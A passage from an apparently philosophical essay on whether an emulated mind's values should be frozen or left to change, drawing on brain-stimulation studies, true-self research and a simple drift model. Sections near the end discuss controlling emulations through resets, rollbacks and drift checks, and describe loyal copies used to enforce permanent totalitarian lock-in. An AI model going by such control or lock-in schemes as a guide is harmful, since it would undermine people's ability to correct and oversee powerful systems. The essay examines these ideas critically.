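Other recent studies are less reassuring, though weaker. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients and their close relatives to judge, typically about four years later, how the patient's personality had changed since stimulation began. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Patients and relatives differed significantly only on agreeableness (trust and consideration for others), which patients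 more often said had increased and relatives more often said had decreased (p = 0.008).

This finding may not hold up, because it relies on a few couples' memories of events long ago. But a 2023 study, *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, found a similar gap. Before surgery, patients, their carers and their doctors gave similar scores for the patients' problems with self-control, motivation and planning. Afterwards, the carers' scores averaged 11.7 and the patients' averaged 3.7, with higher scores meaning more problems. Patients may have overlooked changes that their carers had to live with. Carers may also have blamed the implant for strains that had other causes.

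Arten and Hamdan (2025) compared 23 patients who had both stimulation and medication with 23 who had medication alone and 23 healthy people. Of five broad personality traits, only extraversion differed between the two patient groups, with an average score of 23.0 in the stimulation group and 27.6 in the medication group. This difference is hard to interpret because the stimulation group had been ill for about 17 years and the medication group for about 9, and nobody had tested either group before treatment.

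These results suggest that it's unwise to rely on the edited person alone to report what has changed. An emulation could ask her friends to rate her before and after an edit, and could store the first ratings where the edit couldn't alter them. But the results don't justify the claim that stimulation replaces one person with another, and we can't infer from them how often a more powerful edit would change someone's values.

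### Traits that change and values that change

Most of these studies measured personality, which is different from values. A man who becomes quieter may go to fewer parties but still care about his friends as much as he did before. Pugh and colleagues think that how much an inauthentic change matters should depend on whether it is a change in personality or in values.

They compare two side effects of stimulation. A 70-year-old man became hypersexual and pestered his partner for sex. When the urge passed, he was dismayed that he hadn't been able to control it. His urges had changed but his values seemed not to have, so he could still judge whether easier movement was worth the trouble. In the other example, stimulation makes a patient apathetic about things that used to matter to him. If he says he is happy to continue the treatment, his answer should count for much less, because the treatment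 has affected his reasons for giving it. They would trust his answer more if he gave it with the stimulator off.

On this account, the surgeon's distress is a trait and the importance she gives to patients' pain is a value. If only the distress had fallen, she could decide for herself whether the calm was worth having, as the 70-year-old could decide about his treatment. But in all three versions her view of pain also changed, so in versions A and C her opinion of the edit deserves less trust than if she had only become calmer.

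But traits and values are hard to separate in practice. Pugh and colleagues describe apathy as a failure to be moved by one's values, which might leave the values in place. An apathetic father may still believe that his children matter more than anything, yet fail to get up when they cry. His children get the same treatment whether he has lost the value or only the energy to act on it.

### Good changes and true selves

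Psychologists have found that moral character matters a great deal when people decide what belongs to someone's true self. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants to imagine someone's mind being changed, for example by a brain transplant or a pill, and to judge how far he would still be the same person. Participants judged that losing his moral conscience would change who he was more than losing memories or the ability to recognise objects. The two researchers also surveyed nearly 250 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases, and moral change was again what most made patients seem like different people. Lee and Feldman (2025) note in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* that Feldman and another colleague have since successfully replicated the earlier work on moral traits.

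The direction of a change matters too. Kevin Tobia told people about a man whose character changed after a brain injury. In one version he went from kind to cruel, and in the other from cruel to kind. People were more likely to say he was no longer the same man if he had become cruel, although the two changes were equally large.

In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested whether people see good changes as the true self coming out. In their first experiment, 130 participants read short descriptions of people, such as a neglectful father, whose behaviour had changed for better or worse. Participants chose whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest part of their being, from a surface self learned from society or other people, or from neither. They also rated the true self's role on a scale. They were more likely to credit the true self with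 improvements than with declines.

Lee and Feldman repeated the experiment with 803 Americans and found the same pattern, though the effects were smaller. They can be compared using partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains after setting the others aside. For moral direction, it fell from 0.39 in the original experiment to 0.20 in the new one when people chose between true and surface selves, and from 0.33 to 0.22 when they gave ratings. Even the smaller values are large by the usual standards of psychology.

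This habit might do little harm if everybody agreed about which changes were good, so the second experiment, with 201 participants in the original version, used changes that people disagree about. Some characters moved towards views that liberals favour, and others towards views that conservatives favour. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes towards their own side's views. The effect was small in 2014, at 0.04, and much larger in the replication, at 0.35. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let participants call themselves independent, but the larger study leaves little doubt that the disagreement is real.

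Knobe illustrates the disagreement with the story of Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who taught other men to resist their attraction to men while he felt it himself. Many liberals would say his desires showed who he really was and his religion had taught him to suppress them. A conservative Christian might say his faith was his deepest self and the desires were a temptation. Both could know every fact about his feelings and still disagree about which was his true self.

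People's judgments about someone's true self can depend on their own values, which is a serious problem for using authenticity as an independent test of an edit. Suppose an edit makes an emulation more respectful of tradition. A conservative friend may say that it has brought out her true self, and a liberal friend that it has suppressed it. If either friend then cites her authenticity as evidence about whether her values improved, that friend is counting the same opinion of tradition twice.

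The emulation's sense of being true to herself has a similar weakness. In five studies, Guenther, Zhang and Sedikides (2024) found that seeing oneself in a flattering way increases the feeling of authenticity, which encourages more flattering views. Tess may have felt more herself on Prozac because the drug had uncovered her real character, or because she liked the woman she had become. An edit that raised a mind's opinion of itself would probably make that mind feel authentic too.

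The experiments don't show that true selves are a fiction. Pugh and colleagues observe that the way people usually judge authenticity might not be the way they should judge it. A philosopher could define the true self without reference to goodness and ask people to apply the definition strictly. That would remove the double counting, but then we would need another reason to think that an authentic change was good.

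### Fitting the rest of a life

Pugh and colleagues build the most promising definition of this kind from Laura Ekstrom's work on autonomy. They define the true self as the values and rational beliefs a person holds that fit together, rather than as a hidden core. When two desires conflict, the person decides which is more valuable to satisfy, given everything else she believes and cares about, and the desire she chooses can become part of her true self. Values that fit together tend to last because they support one another, and the person can defend them when someone challenges her.

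Pugh and colleagues argue that a large change in a person's values can be authentic if she can make sense of it through values she already had. They give the example of Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised if he doesn't change, and this persuades him because he already dislikes the idea of dying that way. Pugh and colleagues compare such changes to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailor can replace any plank while standing on others and might replace them all over a lifetime.

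Pugh and colleagues' account helps with an objection that Erler and Tony Hope raised against theories of self-creation. A woman with anorexia who wonders whether her wish to be thin is really hers learns little from hearing that whatever she endorses after careful reflection is authentic, because she wants to know what to endorse and her illness may be shaping her reflection. Pugh and colleagues would have her ask how the wish is connected with her other long-standing values, and whether she can trace its history as a series of changes that made sense to her. They accept that the wish could turn out to be authentic, particularly if she has built her life around it for many years, and they hold that doctors should not declare a value inauthentic merely because it is a symptom.

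Direct edits can also be true to oneself. A woman who agrees to brain stimulation because she wants to care less about her weight can understand the result in light of that wish, even if she doesn't know how the electrodes work. But someone whose antidepressant lifts her mood without changing her feelings of worthlessness may find the new mood alien.

The definition distinguishes the surgeon's three versions better than feelings of authenticity could. In version A, her wish to sleep and finish her operations explains the drop in distress, but not why brief pain should matter less, unless she already had doubts about the patients she had failed by stopping too soon. In version B, her colleagues' arguments may have drawn on those same doubts, but she can't claim them as the cause if she only grew numb. In version C, her wish to remember case histories doesn't help her make sense of her new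 attitude to pain.

The emulated surgeon could check her explanation by asking a backup from before the edit which of its concerns would justify giving pain less weight, without telling it what she had said. If the backup mentioned the abandoned operations, the change would have some basis in her earlier life. If it found no such concern, she may have made up the explanation afterwards to suit her new values.

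Coherence alone is easy to fake. A mind that cares only about chess is automatically coherent, so we have to look at its history to see what is wrong. The requirement that each change make sense excludes the chess edit, since nothing in the woman's love of her family and her work would lead her to give up both. But it doesn't exclude a slow decline. The emulation who gave up her concern for strangers in ten steps wanted a quieter life throughout, and each step makes sense given that wish.

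Pugh and colleagues admit that their account has no easy answer when a person contains two coherent selves, each with its own values, because anything she used to choose between them would belong to one or the other. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest that if most people would consider only one set of values reasonable, we have some reason to think it expresses her true self. Pugh and colleagues object that authenticity is supposed to concern her own values, so it is odd to identify them by consulting other people's. The answer would also depend on who was consulted. If an emulated nobleman were torn between contempt for the peasants and a new sympathy for them, landowners and peasants would disagree about which attitude was reasonable.

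The account can also count a moral insight as foreign to a person because it doesn't fit their other beliefs. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim conflicts with nearly everything he has learned about right and wrong. If he resolved the conflict by asking which side his other beliefs supported, he might well hand Jim over. His friendship with Jim could support the sympathy, but the account doesn't require him to give that friendship more weight than his upbringing.

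Scrooge's story would be just as coherent in reverse. Three ghosts visit a generous man who has always had some fear of poverty, and show him a future in which he has given away too much and dies in a workhouse, forgotten by the people he helped. He wakes on Christmas morning, dismisses his clerk and begins to hoard. His miserliness is as authentic as Scrooge's generosity, because the ghosts told him nothing false, they appealed to a fear he already had, and he can explain why he changed.

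## What is lost if an emulation's values are frozen?

If someone had frozen Scrooge's values on Christmas Eve, the ghosts could not have made him generous. A freeze would also have protected a generous man from ghosts who would have made him a miser. Someone who doubts that any test can tell these two changes apart might reasonably want to prevent both.

An operator could freeze an emulation's values in at least three ways, and the mind would lose much more under some than under others.

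### Ways to freeze a mind

The crudest way to freeze an emulation's values is to stop it from learning anything. The program would keep running, but nothing that happened would permanently change its stored numbers. The surgeon could still hold a conversation and perform any operation she already knew, but she couldn't learn a new technique or remember the next day whom she had operated on.

An operator might instead let her learn facts and skills but keep what she cares about for its own sake fixed. Most people would probably want this kind of freeze, since she could go on working and living among others.

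The operator could also let her change freely and then undo the change. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes organisations that save an emulation at its most productive, start a copy from that state whenever a short task comes up, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take under an hour, because every copy would start fresh and alert. It would also keep values steady. Copies' values might diverge with their experiences, but the copies could consent in advance to being deleted before that happened. The organisation could also test the saved emulation's loyalties beforehand by putting copies of it in staged situations.

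Shulman thinks some people would agree to this. Citing the economist Robin Hanson, he suggests that being replaced by last night's copy might seem no worse than waking with no memory of a night of drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Strictly speaking, none of these copies has frozen values. A copy could have a change of heart while running, but the change would be lost when the copy was deleted soon afterward.

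### When a fixed value meets a new fact

Freezing a mind's values while letting it learn new facts is harder than it sounds. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little anaesthetic, partly because they thought babies barely felt pain. Suppose the surgeon believed this when her values were frozen, and later read the evidence against it. She would start using anaesthetic, and we would naturally say she had applied an old value to a new fact.

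That description is right only if she had always cared about pain no matter who felt it. If she had cared only about the pain of patients who could describe it to her, her concern for babies is a new value and the freeze should have blocked it. She may never have had to choose between these two values, in which case nothing in her mind before the freeze determines which one she had.

New concepts cause the same trouble. Imagine a surgeon who would never take a heart from a living patient. When she formed this value, doctors counted a patient as dead once the heart and breathing had stopped for good. Then ventilators let a heart keep beating after the whole brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors began to count such patients as dead. If the operator freezes her commitment to the words "living patient", she may end up taking hearts she would once have refused to take. If he instead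 freezes the cases in which she would refuse, she can't take account of what doctors have learned about death.

Carlsmith assumes that a brain has no separate part that holds its values. If so, the operator has nothing to lock, and even a purely factual lesson might change what a person cares about. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how institutions might preserve values for very long periods, raises the same problem.

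One remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to restart the original mind whenever a new kind of case comes up, tell it the facts and follow its verdict. The operator could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the case. But those copies would reason their way to an opinion the original never held, which looks a lot like the learning the freeze was supposed to prevent.

A mind with fixed values can also be fooled about what they require. One that cared only about happiness might accept a subtly mistaken argument that a certain machine is twice as happy as a person using the same amount of electricity, and spend everything it has on machines that feel nothing. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit what the mind could think about. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an extreme version, in which an institution blocks all reasoning that might plausibly cause drift and so halts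 progress in philosophy. Stronger guarantees of steady conduct therefore leave the mind less able to learn.

### A decent slaveholder in 1800

Suppose someone could have emulated a Virginia planter in 1800. He keeps his promises and is tender with his children. He also owns forty people, though he thinks whipping is shameful, feeds his slaves better than his neighbours feed theirs, and refuses to sell a child away from its mother. He is a decent man by the standards of his county, so an operator freezes his values.

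If the planter can't learn, he will go on refusing to sell the children and assuming that he may sell the adults. A man who has escaped from slavery might argue with him all day and convince him by evening. But if the operator restores the planter every morning, he would wake up the next day with the values he held in 1800.

If he can learn facts, their effect on him depends largely on his final values. He may care about anybody's suffering and liberty, and make an exception of his slaves only because he believes they feel less than he does and couldn't manage their own lives. Evidence could refute those beliefs, and he could then free them without any change in his final values. But if he also values his family's rank for its own sake, or the mastery of white people over black people, he might keep them enslaved whatever he learned. In a real man, these beliefs and values would be mixed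 together. He would believe his slaves are inferior partly because it suits him, so freezing his values would also preserve his motive for ignoring the evidence.

Inspecting the values of a respectable man of 1800 before freezing them wouldn't have helped much. The inspectors would have been other respectable people of 1800, and most of those he knew would have approved his values. The errors that most need correcting are often ones a mind shares with everyone it would think to consult. Every earlier period had such errors, so ours probably does too.

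### What the frozen mind misses

Freezing the planter's values would harm his slaves most, but a frozen mind also loses something. Values include attachments to particular people. An emulation with fixed values could meet a granddaughter born after the freeze and learn her birthday and favourite songs. It might treat her well because it already cared about its grandchildren in general, but it couldn't come to love her for herself. Similarly, if the values of Callard's student were frozen, she could go to the opera every month for a century and never come to appreciate it as her friend does.

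A mind with frozen values would also find it hard to adapt to a new society. Pettigrew mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they join. An emulation that ran for two hundred years would live through as much change as an emigrant without leaving home, and if its values were frozen, it would remain an outsider.

Ammann argues that blocking legitimate changes in values is a moral harm in its own right. She begins with a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops its members from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about. Most people would call it authoritarian, even if it satisfied everyone's current desires. It exercises arbitrary power over its members and stops them from shaping their own lives.

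She adds that the freedom to develop one's values passes several tests of fairness. By Kant's reasoning, anyone who wants this freedom for herself should want it for others. In John Rawls's thought experiment, people designing a society without knowing their place in it would protect this freedom in case they turned out to need it. John Stuart Mill's case for liberty rests on how often people have been wrong about what is right or valuable, which is a reason to leave room for changing one's mind.

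Ammann also describes how people can lose this ability even when nobody forbids anything. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of people replacing a rich value with a simple measure. Students who judge their education by their grades pay less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which grades don't capture, and so become less likely to notice that anything is missing. An operator who froze a written list of the surgeon's values would cause the same loss at once. Freezing the whole tangle of values in the surgeon's brain would preserve more detail, but she would still lose the ability to correct whatever it left out.

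Even a freeze limited to a person's most basic values could harm them. Real people don't know which of their values are basic, so they can't tell an operator what to freeze. Some may also care, at bottom, about continuing to learn what matters, and a freeze would frustrate that. Such a freeze might be harmless to a perfectly coherent mind, which might never want its basic values to change and might welcome other changes only as better ways to serve them.

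Ammann's argument is strongest when one person freezes another's values. But if the surgeon freezes her own, she can say that she is determining the shape of her own life. Mill thought that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because that one act would give up all his future liberty. A permanent freeze seems similar but less extreme, since she would give up control only over her values.

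### The end-of-history illusion

The surgeon might think she would lose little from a freeze because she expects to stay much the same anyway. Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some participants answered a questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer it ten years later. The study then compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life.

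In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. People predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the past one. This gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50. It was larger for values than for personality, with regression coefficients of 0.46 and 0.14 respectively. In a small follow-up, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see, that week, the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

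Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues didn't follow anyone through the ten years, so participants may have remembered more change than had happened. The researchers had tried to rule this out for personality, using an American survey that tested 3,808 people twice, roughly nine years apart. Actual change in that survey was about as large as the change their own participants remembered, and larger than the change participants predicted. The researchers had no similar check for values.

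Jarrett also objects that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If a woman is sure that her concern for security will move by two points but has no idea which way, the possible rise and fall cancel out. Her best single guess is then her present score, and the study would record her as expecting no change. People may also be right to expect less change than they remember. In *Normative based beliefs*, young adults thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but didn't expect to become more so, which is roughly how those traits develop.

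Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed people over time and measured their values as well as their personality. They tested 155 students a year apart, and another 203 four months apart, around their graduation. Participants changed considerably more than they had predicted. People whose scores fell made the largest mistakes, and many of them had expected to improve. On one personality measure, those who declined fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale after predicting a rise of nearly 4.

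A "decline" in values here meant rating things like kindness or achievement as less important than before, which isn't the same as corruption. Some of the change was also probably noise, because people's answers vary from one sitting to the next, as they did in the study of kidney patients. This variation makes the measured change look larger than the predicted change even if nobody's values have changed.

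Whether people appear to underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change can depend on the method used. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, tracked Americans over three waves of a survey and found that most didn't expect too little change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found the illusion. In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020), Busseri and Harris showed how both results could come from the same data. Only 36 per cent of people expected too little change, while 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent expected too much. But the average change people predicted, ignoring its direction, was 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, less than the 0.97 they experienced.

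Together, these studies make it likely that people underestimate how much their values will change, though the evidence is weaker than the original headline suggested. Someone who expects her values to stay the same will underestimate what she gives up by freezing them. If she also tends to overlook the ways she might get worse, as Molouki's students did, she will underestimate what the freeze would protect her from.

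### Is the present setting the best one?

People also tend to prefer things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the group with the reliable supply preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. About 58 per cent of the group with the unreliable supply preferred to keep theirs, and again fewer than 6 per cent wanted to swap.

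Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we can ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side, and she needs to give a reason. Most possible levels aren't the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

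The surgeon could apply this to the weight she gives her patients' pain. If she would refuse both to raise it and to lower it, she should be able to say why it is right as it stands. If she froze all her values, she would have to defend the present level of every one.

The reversal test is a good way to shake somebody's confidence, but it has limits. LessWrong's entry *reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord accepting that a preference for the status quo is sometimes justified. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test applies to fewer cases than they think, and that they missed a way of meeting its burden of proof. The test also suits quantities that can go up or down, and neither loyalty to a particular friend nor a promise is obviously one of these.

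A further problem with values is that the surgeon would judge the alternatives by her present ones, which naturally favour her present weighting. A realist would call that agreement worthless as evidence, while a subjectivist may think it needs no further explanation. Even if she concludes from the test that some other setting would be better, the test doesn't show which one, or whether a particular edit would move her towards it.

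### Does freezing wrong the emulation?

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, its engineers test her in virtual worlds and adjust her mind whenever they dislike her choices. They erase her memories, roll her back to more productive states, and give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad think this treatment would plainly be wrong if someone did it to a human, and that an emulation with a comparable mind deserves the same protection.

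Bradley and Saad describe ten wrongs. One is stunting, which includes cases where Emma's ability to modify her own values is impaired for reasons that don't benefit her. The company might offer to enhance her memory in compensation, or let her develop freely once testing is over. Bradley and Saad reply that choosing which of a person's abilities to improve and which to suppress violates her autonomy in much the same way. Allowing her to develop later also doesn't undo the wrong of having prevented it.

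If each copy deleted in a reset was a person, an organisation run as Shulman describes might kill thousands of people a day. Keeping backups would reduce that number, but somebody would have to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody ever deleted them.

The company could try to make Emma want all this. Bradley and Saad argue that she can't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent. They also think even a contented servant should have the chance to reflect on her values and perhaps change them. She might then object.

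Their case against a company that freezes an emulation for its own benefit seems strong to me. It is weaker against a freeze that the emulation requests. The surgeon could request one while her mind is untampered and she has a fair idea of what it involves, so her initial consent might be good. Her continued consent would mean less. If the freeze also fixes her opinion of freezing, her later approval is no better evidence than an edited mind's approval of its edit. She could keep some real power to object if she went on learning facts, since she might discover that the freeze served her other values badly.

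### Frozen minds in power

One frozen planter could do terrible harm to forty people, but frozen minds that governed a country could do far more harm, and for longer. Shulman points out that a ruler could copy a loyal saved state billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force. Each copy would be replaced by a fresh one before it had time to develop doubts. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or ban dangerous weapons, but it could equally create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

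Writers on the long-term future call this kind of permanence lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an important feature of the future as locked in when its range of plausible outcomes shrinks greatly. Values have been hard to lock in until now because rulers die, and their successors misremember or reject what they stood for. Standard error correction, however, could keep a digital copy of a mind intact for millions of years. An institution could restart that mind whenever it needed a ruling, and have other minds check its staff for signs of drift. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could probably pursue its original aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it.

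That is a claim about what would be technically possible with advanced artificial intelligence, not a forecast that anyone will try it, and it assumes that people learn to build AI systems that reliably do as intended. But it makes a mistake like the planter's more serious. American slavery ended after its defenders lost a war, and later generations condemned it. An institution that never lost a war, and whose officials never grew old, could not be corrected in either way.

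Stability can also protect good values. People who want democracy to survive for a very long time have some reason to make parts of it hard to change, which is why many constitutions are difficult to amend. But amending them is usually still possible, and the people who decide whether to do it can use what they have learned since the last vote.

### A freeze that ends

Freezing is best defended as a temporary precaution. The first people to edit their own values will understand very little about what they are doing. If the surgeon waits ten years, others may have learned which edits to distress also dull compassion, and she can still make the change then. An operator can lift a freeze later, but if an edit made now corrupts her, she may not want to be corrected, as with Sotala's deluded upload.

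A freeze might even have protected the planter's values. In the decades after 1800, many Southern politicians stopped calling slavery a regrettable necessity and began to praise it as a benefit to everyone. The frozen planter would still have been uneasy about it in 1850. Whether this protection is worth the errors it preserves depends partly on how likely values are to get worse when they are free to change.

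Delaying a change in values may harm people other than the frozen mind. If the planter had waited ten more years to change his values, the people he owned would have spent those years enslaved. The case for a freeze is therefore stronger when the mind has little power over others and when the freeze blocks no more than it needs to. The surgeon could forbid direct edits to her values and still let her colleagues' arguments change her mind. This would not be a full freeze, but it would guard against the edits she understands least.

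Someone also has to be able to end the freeze. If only the surgeon can end it, she will decide whether to do so by the values she had when she froze them. She would do better to set a date on which the freeze ends unless she and some people whose values are not frozen agree to renew it. If the planter had decided alone, he might have renewed a freeze on his own values every year.

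## What is lost if values are left to wander, and when is that worse than freezing them?

If nobody had frozen the planter in 1800, he might have freed his slaves by 1850, or he might have joined the neighbours who were praising slavery by then. Leaving an emulation's values free to change is a similar gamble, and the odds could be worse than for a living person, because an emulation could change faster and in stranger ways, and other people might make money from the changes.

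### Side effects of upgrades

The surgeon in version C only wanted a better memory, but her distress also fell. Surprises like this are likely because each part of the human brain evolved alongside the others and works best when they behave as they always have. Natural selection tested the parts together over thousands of generations, but only in the conditions our ancestors faced. A modest chemical imbalance can make someone psychotic, even though a brain can lose many neurons without much harm. An emulation's fifth upgrade might do damage even if the first did none, because by then the brain is already far from the conditions it evolved for.

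Even running an emulation faster could have side effects. Suppose the surgeon runs at a thousand times human speed, and a patient flinches half a second after her robotic hands make a cut, which is more than eight minutes later for her. People learn to link an action with its result partly because the two come close together, so she might gradually stop connecting her patients' pain with what she does.

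Williams syndrome is a natural example of a physical change that alters what people want. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* explains that about one baby in 7,500 is born with it, missing one copy of 26 to 28 neighbouring genes. People with the syndrome typically seek out company far more than others do. They also often have anxiety, specific phobias and some intellectual disability, and the children find it hard to keep friends. People with an extra copy of the same genes are often autistic or afraid of social situations, so *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* concludes that the genes seem to regulate social motivation according to the number of copies.

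Williams syndrome is not a case of corruption, since loving company is not a moral fault. But it does suggest that an engineer who tried to make an emulation friendlier might also make her anxious. The cause of the friendliness is still uncertain. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thought that the front of the brain dominates in Williams syndrome because the back is unusually small. More recent work, such as *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, links the missing genes to the hormone oxytocin and to brain regions involved in social life, including the amygdala.

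*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* summarises a test for risky enhancements that Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed in 2008. If a change would be an improvement, they ask, why haven't humans already evolved that way? One possible answer is that circumstances have changed. A brain that needs more energy was a serious drawback when food was scarce, but an emulation runs on electricity. Another possible answer is that what natural selection favoured isn't always good, so our ancestors' failure to evolve much concern for strangers is no evidence against such concern. The test gives us reason to expect side effects from an edit that increases compassion, but no reason to think that compassion itself is a mistake.

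People may be mostly happy with how their goals shift, unnoticed, over an ordinary life, but their happiness, like other later endorsement, is weak evidence that the shifts were good. Still, ordinary life rarely turns a decent person into a sadist. Brains adapt well to moderate changes, and families and neighbours usually object to large ones. An upgrade could take a mind beyond the range in which those protections work.

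### What the scan left out

An emulation's values may also drift because the copy was imperfect. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that the danger of value drift is much higher with emulations than with methods such as gene editing, which start from a normal human brain.

He points out that researchers have some grasp of what a neuron does within a second but know little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. The structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are especially important to values, but they are more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more work. He expects researchers to copy as much as they can and fill in the missing details with whatever makes the emulation function. In a human, a normal childhood would have shaped many of those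 details.

It is much easier to check whether an emulation functions than whether it still cares about the same things. Suppose the surgeon's emulation passes every test in its first week, but the program replaces some slow process in her neurons with a substitute that makes habits that bring quick success slightly stronger than her own brain would have. After ten years of performing surgery, she might care a good deal more about finishing on time and less about the patient. Nobody would have edited her, and restoring a backup wouldn't help, because even the first one would contain the faulty substitute.

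Benson-Tilsen can't say how large such errors would be, since nobody has a human emulation to study. If the scan left the original person alive, researchers could compare her with the emulation for a while. But their different lives would change them in different ways even if the copy were perfect, so researchers would need many such pairs to find a consistent difference.

### Copies that suit the market

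The values of a population can change even if no individual's do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copies compete for the same work, so wages fall toward the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

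If the same thing happens in other trades, the most common values will soon be those of the few people who were willing to work for the least. Suppose 10 emulations in a population of 1,000 would gladly work all day for almost nothing. If their number doubles every year while the other 990 make no copies, they will make up about 91 per cent of the population after ten years.

Investors could speed this up. Hanson expects them to lend money to capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay it. He mentions someone might also use drug-like edits or even torture to change an emulation's values, restarting it from the same point after each attempt. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

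He expects selection to favour whatever brings a line of copies the best long-term return, rather than a desire only to make more copies, because emulations that copied themselves recklessly would run out of money. Members of the winning lines would give up luxuries that didn't make them more productive, see little point in raising children, and readily accept deletion.

Hanson isn't alarmed by this. Total wealth should rise, and he thinks someone who chooses to make many poor copies of herself must prefer that to one rich life. But people who would have hated such a world would have few copies in it, so widespread contentment there would be poor evidence that its values were good. Those values need not be bad either, since finding life worth living in hard conditions can be admirable. But the market rewards profitable values whether or not they are right. If hospitals pay by the operation,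 they may prefer the calm surgeon even if she is wrong about pain.

Freezing each emulation's values wouldn't prevent this kind of change. It might even make selection more effective, because every copy would keep exactly the values that had made its line successful.

### Losing the ability to notice

Some edits make later mistakes harder to correct. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes changes to a mind's rules from changes to the mechanism by which it revises them. A bad change to a rule may spoil one skill, but a bad change to the mechanism may leave the mind less able to detect or correct whatever goes wrong next. If an upgrade made the surgeon slightly less inclined to wonder why a patient had complained, it might do no harm that week, but she would learn less from every later complaint.

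Even people with unedited brains don't always notice changes. Koch cites a 2005 experiment on what Petter Johansson and colleagues called choice blindness. They asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly handed them the rejected one, and asked why they had chosen it. Many people explained a choice they hadn't made. A quick choice between strangers' faces matters much less than a person's values, and people would surely be quicker to notice a change in how they felt about their children. Still, the experiment shows that someone can give a fluent, false explanation of their preferences without being dishonest.

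Whole societies may have a similar weakness. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson observes that large changes in values often follow a fight between factions. The winners then tell stories about why everyone should welcome the outcome, and he asks how far we can trust them. That is a reason to look for evidence beyond the winners' stories, though the winners are sometimes right, as the opponents of slavery were.

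### A simple model of drift

Whether changing values are worse than frozen ones depends on how quickly a mind corrects its errors and how quickly it acquires new ones. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the comparison, but nobody has fitted it to a real mind.

Suppose that there are right values for the surgeon to have, and let x be the distance between hers and those. Reflection reduces the distance at a rate k, while random disturbances add a variance of s² each year. Over a short time dt, her distance changes by

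dx = −kx dt + s dW,

where dW stands for a small random push in either direction. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes it as a balance between a steady pull towards one point and random fluctuations away from it.

Squaring the distance treats errors in both directions alike and counts large errors more heavily. If her distance is x₀ at the start, her expected squared error after t years is

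x₀²e^(−2kt) + (s²/2k)(1 − e^(−2kt)).

The first part is what remains of her original error, which fades as she reflects. The second is the error that disturbances have added and reflection has not yet removed. If an operator freezes her values, her squared error stays at x₀² permanently.

Now let x₀ be 1 and s² be 0.05, so that freezing gives a squared error of 1.

| The surgeon's values | Squared error after 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
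|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free, with strong reflection (k = 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Free, with weak reflection (k = 0.01) | 1.27 | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| Free, with no reflection (k = 0) | 1.5 | 3.5 | Grows without limit |

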